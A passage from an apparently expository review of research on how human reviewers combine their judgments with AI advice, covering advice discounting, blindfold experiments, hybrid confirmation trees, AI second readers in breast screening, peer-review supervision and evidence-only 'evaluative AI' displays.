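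In each of four experiments, between 16% and 32% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed something, although most of them couldn't identify the country. Trouche and colleagues analysed only those who hadn't reported noticing anything. If people favor their own estimates because they remember good reasons for them, these participants should have favored the number labelled as advice on the swapped questions, because it was really their own, and the weight of advice should have been above 0.5. Instead, they mostly stayed close to whichever number they believed was theirs. The weight averaged between 0.22 and 0.39 on the swapped questions and between 0.16 and 0.23 on the ordinary ones.

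The label was not the only influence, because in three of the four experiments people gave more weight to the advice when it was really their own answer. Trouche and colleagues suspected that repetition played a part, since people tend to believe claims they have seen before. When the participant had previously entered both numbers, the advice was given a weight of 0.26 on the swapped questions, compared with 0.39 in the first experiment.

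People might also invent reasons for any number they think is theirs. To test this, Trouche and colleagues told participants in the fourth experiment to answer as quickly as possible, which should have left less time to think of reasons. Discounting was just as strong. But the test was weak, because participants took 5.4 seconds on average, less than a second faster than before.

The evidence against the other explanations is mixed. Trouche and colleagues note that anchoring usually fades quickly, whereas people still discount advice after doing other tasks in between. They also cite Soll and Mannes, who found that people overrate themselves relative to their advisors but discount advice even after accounting for this. In Trouche and colleagues' own data, more accurate participants did not discount advice more, but Yaniv had found in three experiments that more knowledgeable people did.

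Trouche and colleagues propose that people discount what others tell them by default, because other people's interests differ from their own, and that trust or a good argument can overcome this. They call this explanation vigilant conservatism. They reached it largely by ruling out others and did not test its evolutionary part directly. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* similarly argues that discounting looks like a mistake only on a narrow view. Participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but in everyday life being too trusting can do them great harm. A reviewer whose job is to catch an AI's errors has good reason for some of the same caution.

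The swapping experiments do support the case against judging first. People were reluctant to move away from a number labelled as their own answer, even when they had never given that answer. A screen that shows a radiologist her recorded finding next to the AI's also labels the finding as hers, so she may favor it even if she has forgotten why she made it.

### The blindfold experiments

In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested whether people would use advice better if they had no opinion of their own. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods and earned a small bonus for each final answer within 15% of the truth. Students in the "full-view" group saw the food's name, gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final one. Students in the "blindfold" group saw only a letter in place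 of the name, so they had to base their answer on six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

The blindfolded students were more accurate, with estimates off by 66.0 calories on average, compared with 76.2 for the full-view students. The full-view students had started with an average error of 91.2 calories, and they kept their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. With six opinions available (their own and five others), they did about as well as the average of two picked at random, while the blindfolded students did about as well as the average of three.

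In the second study, none of the 89 students gave a first estimate. The full-view students saw the food's name and six other estimates together and answered once. The third study had 92 students and five estimates per question. The blindfolded students answered using only the advice, then learned what the food was and answered again. The confidence figures in the table show how likely students thought it was that their answer was within 15% of the true value.

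| Study | What students had when they answered | Average error (calories) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food and own first estimate, then advice | 76.2 | 56% |
| 1 | Advice only | 66.0 | 47% |
| 2 | Food and advice together | 76.0 | 56% |
| 2 | Advice only | 66.1 | 48% |
| 3 | Food and advice together | 78.2 | 58% |
| 3 | Advice only | 63.9 | 44% |
| 3 | Advice first, then food | 66.2 | 60% |

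The second study suggests that having a view affects how people use advice, whether or not they write that view down. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think that students who knew the food formed an estimate in their heads and then favored the advice closest to it. The result also counts against the idea that people discount advice because they feel committed to an answer they recorded. But the students worked alone on neutral questions, and a radiologist whose colleagues can see her first finding may feel more committed to it.

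The same result is a problem for the usual AI-first order, because the improvement came from keeping the case itself hidden. A radiologist who sees the AI's reading together with the scan is in the position of the full-view students in the second study, who were no more accurate than those who had judged first (76.0 against 76.2). This comparison is rough, because it is across two studies with different students, and one group saw an extra piece of advice. But nothing in these experiments suggests that showing the advice with the case works better than asking for a judgment first.

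The third study is closest to a procedure a hospital could use. The radiologist would see the AI's reading, commit to a provisional finding, and then look at the scan. Students who followed this sequence changed their answers about 80% of the time after learning what the food was, and were still more accurate than the full-view group. But learning what the food was did not improve their accuracy. Their average error went from 63.9 to 66.2 calories, a change that could easily be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 44% to 60%. The students' own knowledge added almost nothing to five other opinions, whereas a hospital employs a radiologist because it expects her reading of the scan to add something.

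The blindfolded students also had several opinions to compare. One sample set of estimates for an orange included 90, 84, 320, 140 and 50 calories. Someone who doesn't know the food is an orange can still see that 320 is much higher than the rest. If 320 were the only estimate, she would have no reason to doubt it. A blindfolded reviewer with a single AI has no other opinions to combine with its answer and no way to detect a bad advisor, so her provisional finding would repeat the AI's answer.

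Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge that blindfolding may be less practical outside the laboratory, and that suspending judgment matters less when the person deciding knows more than the advisors. Their own studies used only numerical estimates, but they cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people who had first chosen one of three options made less use of other group members' opinions. Their closest real-world example is a panel of physicians that drew up guidelines for gallbladder surgery. The panel's administrator could not express an opinion and combined the members' ratings with an averaging formula. Averaging would also have helped the students in the three studies, where the simple average of the available estimates was off by 54 to 58 calories, a smaller error than any group of students achieved.

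### When there is only one advisor

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared giving people a single piece of advice before and after they formed their own opinion. Participants guessed the ages of people in photographs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes an experiment with 1,232 participants in which some of the advice was good and some was far too high or too low. Participants who judged first were more accurate with both kinds of advice. Those who saw the advice first stayed too close to the bad advice and moved away from the good. Advice in either order led to more accurate guesses than no advice.

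This is the most direct evidence against showing the AI's answer from the start, and it weakens the argument from egocentric discounting. Seeing advice before judging can also lead people to underuse good advice, as judging first does, and it may leave them more easily misled by bad advice. The participants guessed ages with advice from other people, so the result may not hold for a reviewer working with an AI that is far more accurate than she is.

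People may be too ready to take advice from an AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. When rewarded for accuracy, participants sought the AI's advice less, declined to answer somewhat more often and were more accurate. The study treats egocentric discounting as a normal safeguard for independent judgment. A radiologist who can't tell whether a scan is clear should say so, because her uncertainty is a reason to ask a colleague. An AI's confident answer could stop her from asking.

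## The case for keeping the two judgments apart

A radiologist who sees the AI's reading, whether before or after making her own, has to weigh one against the other, and the evidence so far suggests that people do this badly. Supporters of separate judgments conclude that nobody should have to do it. They would have the radiologist and the AI read each scan separately, and let a rule or another person settle any disagreement.

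A radiologist who never sees the AI's reading only has to be good at reading scans. One who sees it also has to tell when the AI is wrong, which Green and Chen's participants could not do reliably in any arrangement. Keeping the judgments apart gives the hospital a record of the radiologist's uninfluenced findings, as having her judge first would. It also means she never has to defend or abandon a finding after seeing the AI's answer.

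### The hybrid confirmation tree

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary AI advice with a simple version of this idea, the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI judge a yes-or-no case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. Otherwise, a second person decides the case. At least one person has therefore reached each final answer independently.

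If people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent, then

accuracy of the tree = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The terms cover the three ways to end up with the right answer. The first person and the AI are both right, or only the first person is right and the tie-breaker backs her, or only the AI is right and the tie-breaker backs the AI. With people at 0.70 and the AI at 0.80, the sum is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, which is better than either achieves alone. Over 1,000 cases, the results would look like this:

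| First person | AI | Tie-breaker | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | 560 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 98 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 42 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 168 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not needed | 60 | Wrong |

The AI's answer stands unless two people separately reach the opposite one. They overturn a correct answer only when both are wrong, which happens 9% of the time. But they also correct a mistake only when both are right, which happens 49% of the time, whereas a single radiologist working without the AI would be right on 70% of the same cases. So even if all the errors are independent, the tree is a weaker check on the AI's mistakes than one unaided person. It is still more accurate overall because the AI is usually right.

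The tree helps only if the people are reasonably good at the task. If their accuracy is 0.51 and the AI's is still 0.80, the tree's accuracy falls to about 0.66, and the hospital would do much better to use the AI alone. The tree beats the AI only if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI. That probability is about 0.84 when each person's accuracy is 0.70, but only about 0.52 when it is 0.51.

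The tree also takes more human labor than a single reviewer. In the 0.70 and 0.80 example, the first person and the AI disagree on 38% of cases, so each case takes 1.38 people on average. A vote among three people, where the third votes only if the first two disagree, would take more, at 2.42 people per case, and be right 78% of the time.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared the tree with such a vote on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrests. The tree was more accurate than the vote on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments. It was less accurate than the AI alone on all six, even where the AI was only slightly better than the people. Under the independence formula, the tree should be more accurate than the AI in those cases.

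Since most of these AI systems give a probability, users can also choose how high it must be for the AI to answer yes. If a hospital set its AI to flag every scan, it could dismiss a scan only after two radiologists had separately cleared it. If it set the AI to flag none, it would call a patient back only after two radiologists had found something suspicious. Settings in between let the hospital trade missed cancers against false alarms, which it can't easily do by instructing its radiologists.

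### The comparison with advised reviewers

To compare the tree with AI advice, Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Four were medical, with dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists judging growths in colonoscopy videos. In the other six, participants, most of them lay people, judged online reviews, news headlines, possible deepfakes and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without advice and worked out what the tree would have decided with each pair. They compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

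The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points and by 4.45 on average, although the smallest differences could be due to chance. The share of cases that needed a tie-breaker ranged from 20% for expert endoscopists to 49% for hotel reviews, where participants had to spot fakes. It was 22% for book reviews.

Part of this gain may come from the extra labour, because the tree used two people on up to half the cases while the advised reviewers worked alone. A hospital that can afford a tie-breaker could instead give its advised radiologists a second opinion on difficult scans, and the reanalysis doesn't show which would work better. In some of the original studies, the advised reviewers judged each case first and then revised, and in others they saw the advice with the case, so the reanalysis compares the tree with a mixture of the two orders.

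The results were similar when the AI also explained its answers. Four of the datasets included versions with explanations, 16 in all. The tree was more accurate than the advised reviewers in 11 of these, about equal in two and worse in three. Those three all came from the hotel reviews, where unaided participants were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. When participants saw the AI's answer together with a statement of how accurate it was, they beat the tree by 6 points. People who can barely do a task gain more from following a good AI than from voting against it.

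In the datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, Berger and colleagues also split them by skill. Compared with receiving advice, being the first person in the tree raised accuracy by 8 points for the weakest third, 3.2 points for the middle third and 1.9 points for the strongest. The gain for the weakest people rose to 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but when the tie-breaker came from the weakest third, people at every level did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could therefore have junior radiologists read every scan and save its senior ones for the disputes.

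### When the AI was wrong

An average gain in accuracy is weak evidence of how well people check the AI. The tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than advised reviewers when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the tree was also 17.2 points less accurate than people who had no AI.

The tree still did better on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, it would give about 80 more right answers than the advised reviewers where the AI was right, and let through about 27 more of the AI's errors. A hospital might not find that worthwhile. The advised reviewers would be the better choice if letting through one of the AI's errors does more than about three times as much harm as losing one of its right answers.

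The difference arises in how each method settles disputes:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker reached the right answer | 71% | 47% |
| Advised reviewer ended with the right answer | 34% | 80% |

The advised reviewers reached 80% mostly because they were reluctant to change their minds, and only partly because they could spot the AI's mistakes. In these disputes their own first answer was right, so they only had to keep it. They also kept their first answer in 66% of the disputes where it was wrong. They followed the AI somewhat more often when it was right (34%) than when it was wrong (20%), so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not much. Egocentric discounting, which leads reviewers to reject so much good advice, also led them to reject bad advice here.

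The tie-breakers had no first answer to protect and had not seen the AI's answer, yet they agreed with it in 53% of the disputes where it was wrong. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have been right about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. They might even have done better where it was wrong, because another person had just got those cases right. If they had been right in 71% of those cases, as they were when the AI was right, they would have come within 9 points of the advised reviewers instead of falling 33 points short.

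Hiding the AI's answer from people gave them procedural independence but not statistical independence. The tie-breakers and the AI looked at the same image or text, and what made a case misleading for one often made it misleading for the other. A harmless mole that looks like a melanoma can fool both a dermatologist and a program. Training may add to the overlap. In one of the skin cancer studies, the AI had learned from dermatologists' notes on which features of each lesion supported the diagnosis, so it may have picked up some of their habits. In all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people and the AI gave the same answer more often than their accuracy alone would produce. In five of the six, people agreed with one another even more than with the AI. An AI may therefore be a more independent second opinion than another person, but its errors still overlap with the reviewer's, much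 as the errors of Knight and Leveson's programmers overlapped.

Some of these figures are rough. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to compare the groups to estimate how often reviewers switched. Two of the original studies also let the AI give an undecided answer, which counted as wrong. An undecided answer may mislead reviewers less than a confident wrong one, so the 80% may make the advised reviewers' task look harder than it was.

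The larger limitation is that this was a reanalysis, not a new trial, and none of the tie-breakers knew they were breaking a tie. In a working hospital, a radiologist who received only disputed scans would soon realise it, which could change how she reads them. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read 758 breast scans, half of them from women with cancer, without telling them the proportion. The radiologists caught 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. Other radiologists had caught 61% and cleared 98% when they read the same scans in routine screening, where cancer is rare. The study's readers also lacked earlier scans and patient histories, which may explain part of the difference. But the results suggest that a tie-breaker's accuracy on ordinary cases does not reliably predict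 her accuracy when she reads only disputed ones.

### AI as a second reader in breast screening

Breast screening is a natural place to try separate judgments, because many countries already have two people read every scan. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains that the second reader may or may not see the first reader's decision, depending on the programme. An arbitration panel settles disagreements, and in some places it also reviews every scan the readers find suspicious. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review of 13 publications, identifies three uses of AI. The AI can replace the second reader, decide how many people read a scan, or mark the image for people who still make the decision, and only the first use keeps the judgments apart.

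Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested an AI second reader with real arbitrators. They used old scans from two London screening centres, covering 45,602 women after exclusions. In the human arm, they used two readers' original decisions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of an AI system from Google. Pairs drawn from 22 specialists then arbitrated the cases that needed it. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reader had wanted to recall for further tests.

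| After arbitration | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women cleared | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The AI arm met the study's target of being no more than 5 points worse on either measure. The share of cancers recalled looks low because Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and also counted cancers that the original readers had missed and that appeared between screenings or at the next one.

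Replacing the second reader with the AI cut the number of human readings by 46% rather than half, because the 8.7% of cases the AI could not process would still need two human readers. Arbitrations also rose, by 22% at the centre that already reviewed every proposed recall and by 142% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by 44% at the first centre and 36% at the second.

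Pairing a human reader with the AI instead of a second human raised the share of all cancers flagged before arbitration from about 56% to about 65%. Part of the increase came from flagging more women overall, including more healthy ones. But most of the extra cancers were ones that the original screening had missed. Of the 371 cancers that surfaced later, the two human readers had flagged about 51 before arbitration, while the human reader and the AI had flagged about 124.

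Arbitration removed most of this advantage. Afterward, the AI arm recalled about 31 of those 371 cancers and the human arm about 21, so Warren and colleagues concluded that using the AI did not lead to earlier detection. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 mistaken recalls, which is why so few healthy women faced further tests.

Some of the 93 decisions to overrule the AI are easy to defend. Specialists had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of these women, and in 36 cases the AI had marked the wrong place. Its recall was right only by luck, and an arbitrator who examined the marked spot would have found nothing there. The arbitrators could also compare a scan with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse. But in 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still overruled it.

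Unlike the tie-breakers in the hybrid confirmation tree, these arbitrators saw the AI's marks on the images and the human reader's opinion on paper before deciding, so they still had to weigh the AI's answer. Most reported afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" it. Separate readings can reveal a disagreement, but the final decision depends on how the arbitrators handle it. Where the centre arbitrated only disagreements, nobody looked again at the cancers that both the AI and the first reader had missed.

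Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied double reading without this separation, where the second reader could see the first reader's marks. Four radiologists read scans from 220 women after an AI or another radiologist had read them. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading if it came from the AI. Even so, their final decisions were less accurate after the AI (80.8%) than after a colleague (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than they could correct. With AI and human first readers combined, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%).

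Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a more direct drawback of sharing the AI's reading. When their radiologists reread the same 758 scans six weeks later with the AI's scores on the screen, the share of cancers they caught fell from 81% to 75%. The AI's advice also spared many healthy women a recall, raising the share cleared from 67% to 86%. Both changes brought the radiologists closer to the AI they were supposed to complement, which on its own caught 69% of cancers and cleared 96% of healthy women.

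The best-known trial result in this field comes from Sweden's randomised MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women. Radiologists working with AI support found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists using standard methods, according to Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026). But MASAI did not keep the two judgments apart, so it does not settle whether separate readings are better. In Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, kept both human readers and added the AI as an independent third. A consensus conference reviewed any scan that a reader or the AI flagged as highly suspicious, so the AI could add a case for discussion but could not replace anyone's reading.

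A much larger test of the AI as second reader, the EDITH trial, is under way in the United Kingdom and will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). It has no results yet. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the technology will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

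### Mutual supervision in peer review

Doctors eventually learn whether a scan showed cancer, but many judgments have no such test. When reviewers decide whether a scientific paper is original or important enough to publish, nobody can check their answer at the time. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that people and AI systems supervise each other's reviews. Its main principle is that whoever writes a critique should not also decide how much it counts.

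The proposal has two tracks. In one, an AI writes a critique of the paper without giving a score. Human supervisors then note where they agree or disagree and what the AI left out, before they score the paper themselves. In the other, human reviewers write the critiques, and an AI works out what score each critique supports and checks whether the criticisms are accurate and serious enough to affect the decision. The two tracks don't share work in progress. Their results go to the area chair, the senior reviewer who recommends acceptance or rejection, without being combined by a formula.

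The two-track version could also save labour. Four ordinary reviews require four people to study the paper in full, whereas this version produces four judgments from two full human reviews and two people supervising one AI critique. That takes less human effort as long as supervising is quicker than reviewing.

Wang and colleagues tried the procedure on one paper, which a leading machine learning conference had rejected in 2025. The original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10, where 6 is just above the threshold for acceptance. Four new supervisors read a critique by ChatGPT 5.1 and gave scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. In the other track, the AI read the original reviews without their scores and inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8. It inferred the first 6 from the review that had given a 3, and flagged that review as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. An experienced area chair considered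 all of this and also rejected the paper.

All four supervisors found the work easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their output. The trial had one paper and five participants, so it shows only that people can carry out the procedure. The two tracks are separate from each other, but the separation is incomplete because the human supervisors see the AI's critique before they form a view, as in the AI-first order. All four read the same critique, and two never opened the paper. Their close agreement may therefore reflect what the critique happened to include, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and an area chair who treated it as four independent opinions would be too confident.

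The trial also gave a small hint of why the writer and the checker should be different. When Wang and colleagues had the AI check its own critique, it found nothing wrong, although it had found fault with all four human reviews. It also gave the paper an 8, a higher score than any of the four people who had read the same critique gave.

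## The case for changing what the AI shows

A radiologist may see the AI's verdict after she reads the scan, alongside it, or never, but in each case the AI produces a verdict and somebody has to decide how much to believe it. A fourth position is that the verdict itself causes the harm, whenever it is shown. Its supporters would have the AI mark a shadow on the scan, find last year's image of the same spot, or list the signs that fit a tumour, and leave the conclusion to the radiologist. She would still benefit from the AI's search but would have no verdict to defer to.

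### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023) developed this idea in detail in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and called it evaluative AI. He asks readers to imagine two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always says which decision he thinks is right and then gives his reasons. Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you the evidence for and against it, but never gives you an answer. Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, and three preferred Bluster.

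Like Bluster, most AI decision aids present the case for only one option. Miller thinks explanations don't change this, because they only support the AI's own answer. A doctor who suspects a different disease can find out why the AI rejected it, but not what evidence supports it. Miller has the same objection to asking reviewers to judge first, which delays the AI's advice but still gives them the case for only one option.

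The alternative draws on research into how experts decide. Experts use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely explanations, then look for evidence on each. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that an early opinion is useful if the reviewer tests it.

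Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions in which the AI highlights three of seven possible diagnoses that it rates as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows her that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then do the same for melanoma. The tool never picks one of the three, but the shortlist already narrows the choice, and the doctor may never consider the other four diagnoses even if one of them is correct.

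Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that are infrequent enough to leave time for exploring options. This may exclude a radiologist with a long queue of routine scans. He also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more effort.

### Two tests with opposite results

Le and colleagues, with Miller among them, built a version of evaluative AI and compared it with ordinary recommendations. Their system measures how strongly each feature of a case supports an option:

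weight of evidence = log [P(feature, if the option is true) / P(feature, if it is false)]

Suppose 40% of expensive houses have an excellent kitchen, but only 10% of other houses do. The ratio is 4 and its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so an excellent kitchen is evidence that a house is expensive. A feature that is more common among the other houses has a negative weight and is evidence that a house is not expensive.

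In the experiment, 302 online participants judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without learning which price it supported. The third group used evaluative AI, which showed the evidence for all three prices but no prediction.

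| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Chose another answer when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average squared error of stated probabilities (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Evaluative AI led to the best probability estimates and took no longer than the other displays. Compared with a recommendation, it kept people from adopting about 21 of every 100 wrong answers, but also about 7 of every 100 right ones. This is a net benefit when the AI is wrong half the time. If the same rates held for an AI that was right more than about three quarters of the time, people would lose more right answers than the wrong answers they avoided.

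The experiment had no unaided group, so some of the participants who chose the AI's wrong answer may have reached it by themselves. Participants could also work out the AI's hidden prediction by comparing the charts, because when all options start out equally likely, this system predicts whichever one has the highest total weight. One house had sold for a high price, but all the evidence favoured a medium price and much of it counted strongly against a high one. In a follow-up where people explained their choices, every participant who saw this evidence answered "medium".

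Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from evaluative AI. His 375 participants in Germany read 20 facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income. Those with evaluative AI could click to see the evidence for and against. Their average squared error was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without AI and 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's estimate. These differences could be due to chance, since each participant made four judgments and the AI was only slightly better than the people it advised. But participants took longer with evaluative AI than with only the estimate, averaging 52 seconds per judgment compared with 41.

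Only 63% of the participants with evaluative AI opened the evidence in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6 of the person's characteristics on average, compared with 2.0 for those who saw only a recommendation and 3.1 for those without AI. This also casts doubt on the idea that evidence makes people think harder about a case.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

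*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of what to show a reviewer. Participants judged whether single sentences from Google's chatbot, Gemini, were factually accurate. The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers to real users and took the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the truth.

Jain and colleagues also trained a version of Gemini to do the checking. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, selects word-for-word quotations from the results, explains whether they support the claims, and gives a verdict on the sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

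The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Majority votes by paid online raters, working without the AI, were correct on 80.6%. The AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, so Jain and colleagues accepted its verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone. The researchers chose the cut-off and measured the gain on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

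Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it judged less accurately than they did. They compared nine forms of assistance with none, using a separate group of about 70 raters for each. Some raters saw only the AI's web searches, and others also saw the quotations it had selected. Further groups saw combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one saw arguments for both answers. The displays warned raters that the material could be misleading. The table shows how often individual raters were right with three of these forms of assistance. The researchers do not report the 45% figure, but their other averages imply it.

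| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 71.3% in the first row happens to equal the majority-vote score above, but it covers only the sentences that the AI judged correctly.)

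Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained the most when the AI was right but were badly misled when it was wrong. The quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong. In those cases accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could be chance. No other form of assistance helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. The quotations were also the only form that made raters significantly more accurate overall than they were unaided, although their small lead over the fullest displays could also be chance.

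These results only partly support the view that the verdict itself causes the harm. Raters clearly overrelied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, their accuracy on cases the AI got wrong fell by less, and the drop was not quite statistically significant. A verdict may therefore be less dangerous when shown alone.

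Showing only the evidence also had an advantage on these sentences because the AI was wrong about two in five of them. At the rates in the table, showing the AI's verdicts would produce higher overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about three quarters of the time, though raters would still miss more of its mistakes. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat the quotations where the AI was more confident. The best display for the cases a hospital sends to its radiologists may therefore be a poor choice if used for all its cases.

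To see how well the whole system could perform, the researchers collected more ratings from people who had the quotations, enough for a majority vote. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences and brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Part of this improvement may come from practice, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again.

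Routing by confidence leaves many of the AI's errors unchecked by humans. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off, so no rater examined them. These make up roughly three quarters of the errors left in the combined system, and a better display for raters can't remove any of them.

A hospital could also show nothing when the AI has low confidence in its answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making treatment decisions. Their accuracy was 55% when they saw inaccurate predictions and 62% when the system withheld them, a difference that could be due to chance. But withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more conditions that needed treatment, perhaps because some of them took a missing prediction as reassurance.

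Jain and colleagues varied what raters saw but not when they saw it. Every assisted rater saw the AI's material alongside the sentence, which is the AI-first order. No group judged first and then saw the verdict, so we don't know whether delaying the full display would have prevented overreliance as effectively as removing the verdict did. The two remedies can also be combined. A radiologist could study the scan with the AI's evidence beside it, record a finding, and only then see the AI's conclusion.

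### When the raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Individual raters working without help now correctly judged 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were correct 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than raters had been earlier with the quotations.

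The quotations no longer made any difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Sending those sentences to people was still worthwhile, and brought the combined system's accuracy to 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the quotations. But every form of assistance made raters slower in the earlier experiments, so it would slow experienced raters without making them more accurate.

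Paying raters for accuracy had a similar effect to practice. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided raters offered this bonus were right on 67% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 61% without the bonus. When raters were offered the bonus, the quotations gave no significant benefit, and those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still overrelied on them. So a skilled or well-motivated reviewer may gain little from the AI's evidence and can still be misled by its conclusions.

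But professional reviewers do sometimes benefit from a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians simulated cases of injured children and about two minutes to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a screen collected the important findings as they came in, and in others it also gave a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time. When clinicians saw both the findings and a recommendation, their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times what they were without AI. When they saw only the findings, the odds were 1.26 times as high. That smaller increase could be chance, and so could the difference between the two screens.

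The recommendation appeared only after the clinicians had heard the whole case, and most had answered by then. In a third of the decisions, they had already moved on to the next case and never saw it. For many of the others, the screen worked much like a judge-first order, with the recommendation serving as a late second opinion. One physician said that a recommendation they disagreed with was useful even when wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". Twelve of the 35 clinicians ignored the recommendations altogether.

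### Whether selected evidence can steer a reviewer

An AI that gives no verdict still chooses what the reviewer reads. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, measured how much that choice can influence people's answers. They used multiple-choice questions from English reading exams. For each possible answer, right or wrong, a program picked the sentence from the passage that would best persuade another AI model of that answer. People then read only that sentence and answered the question.

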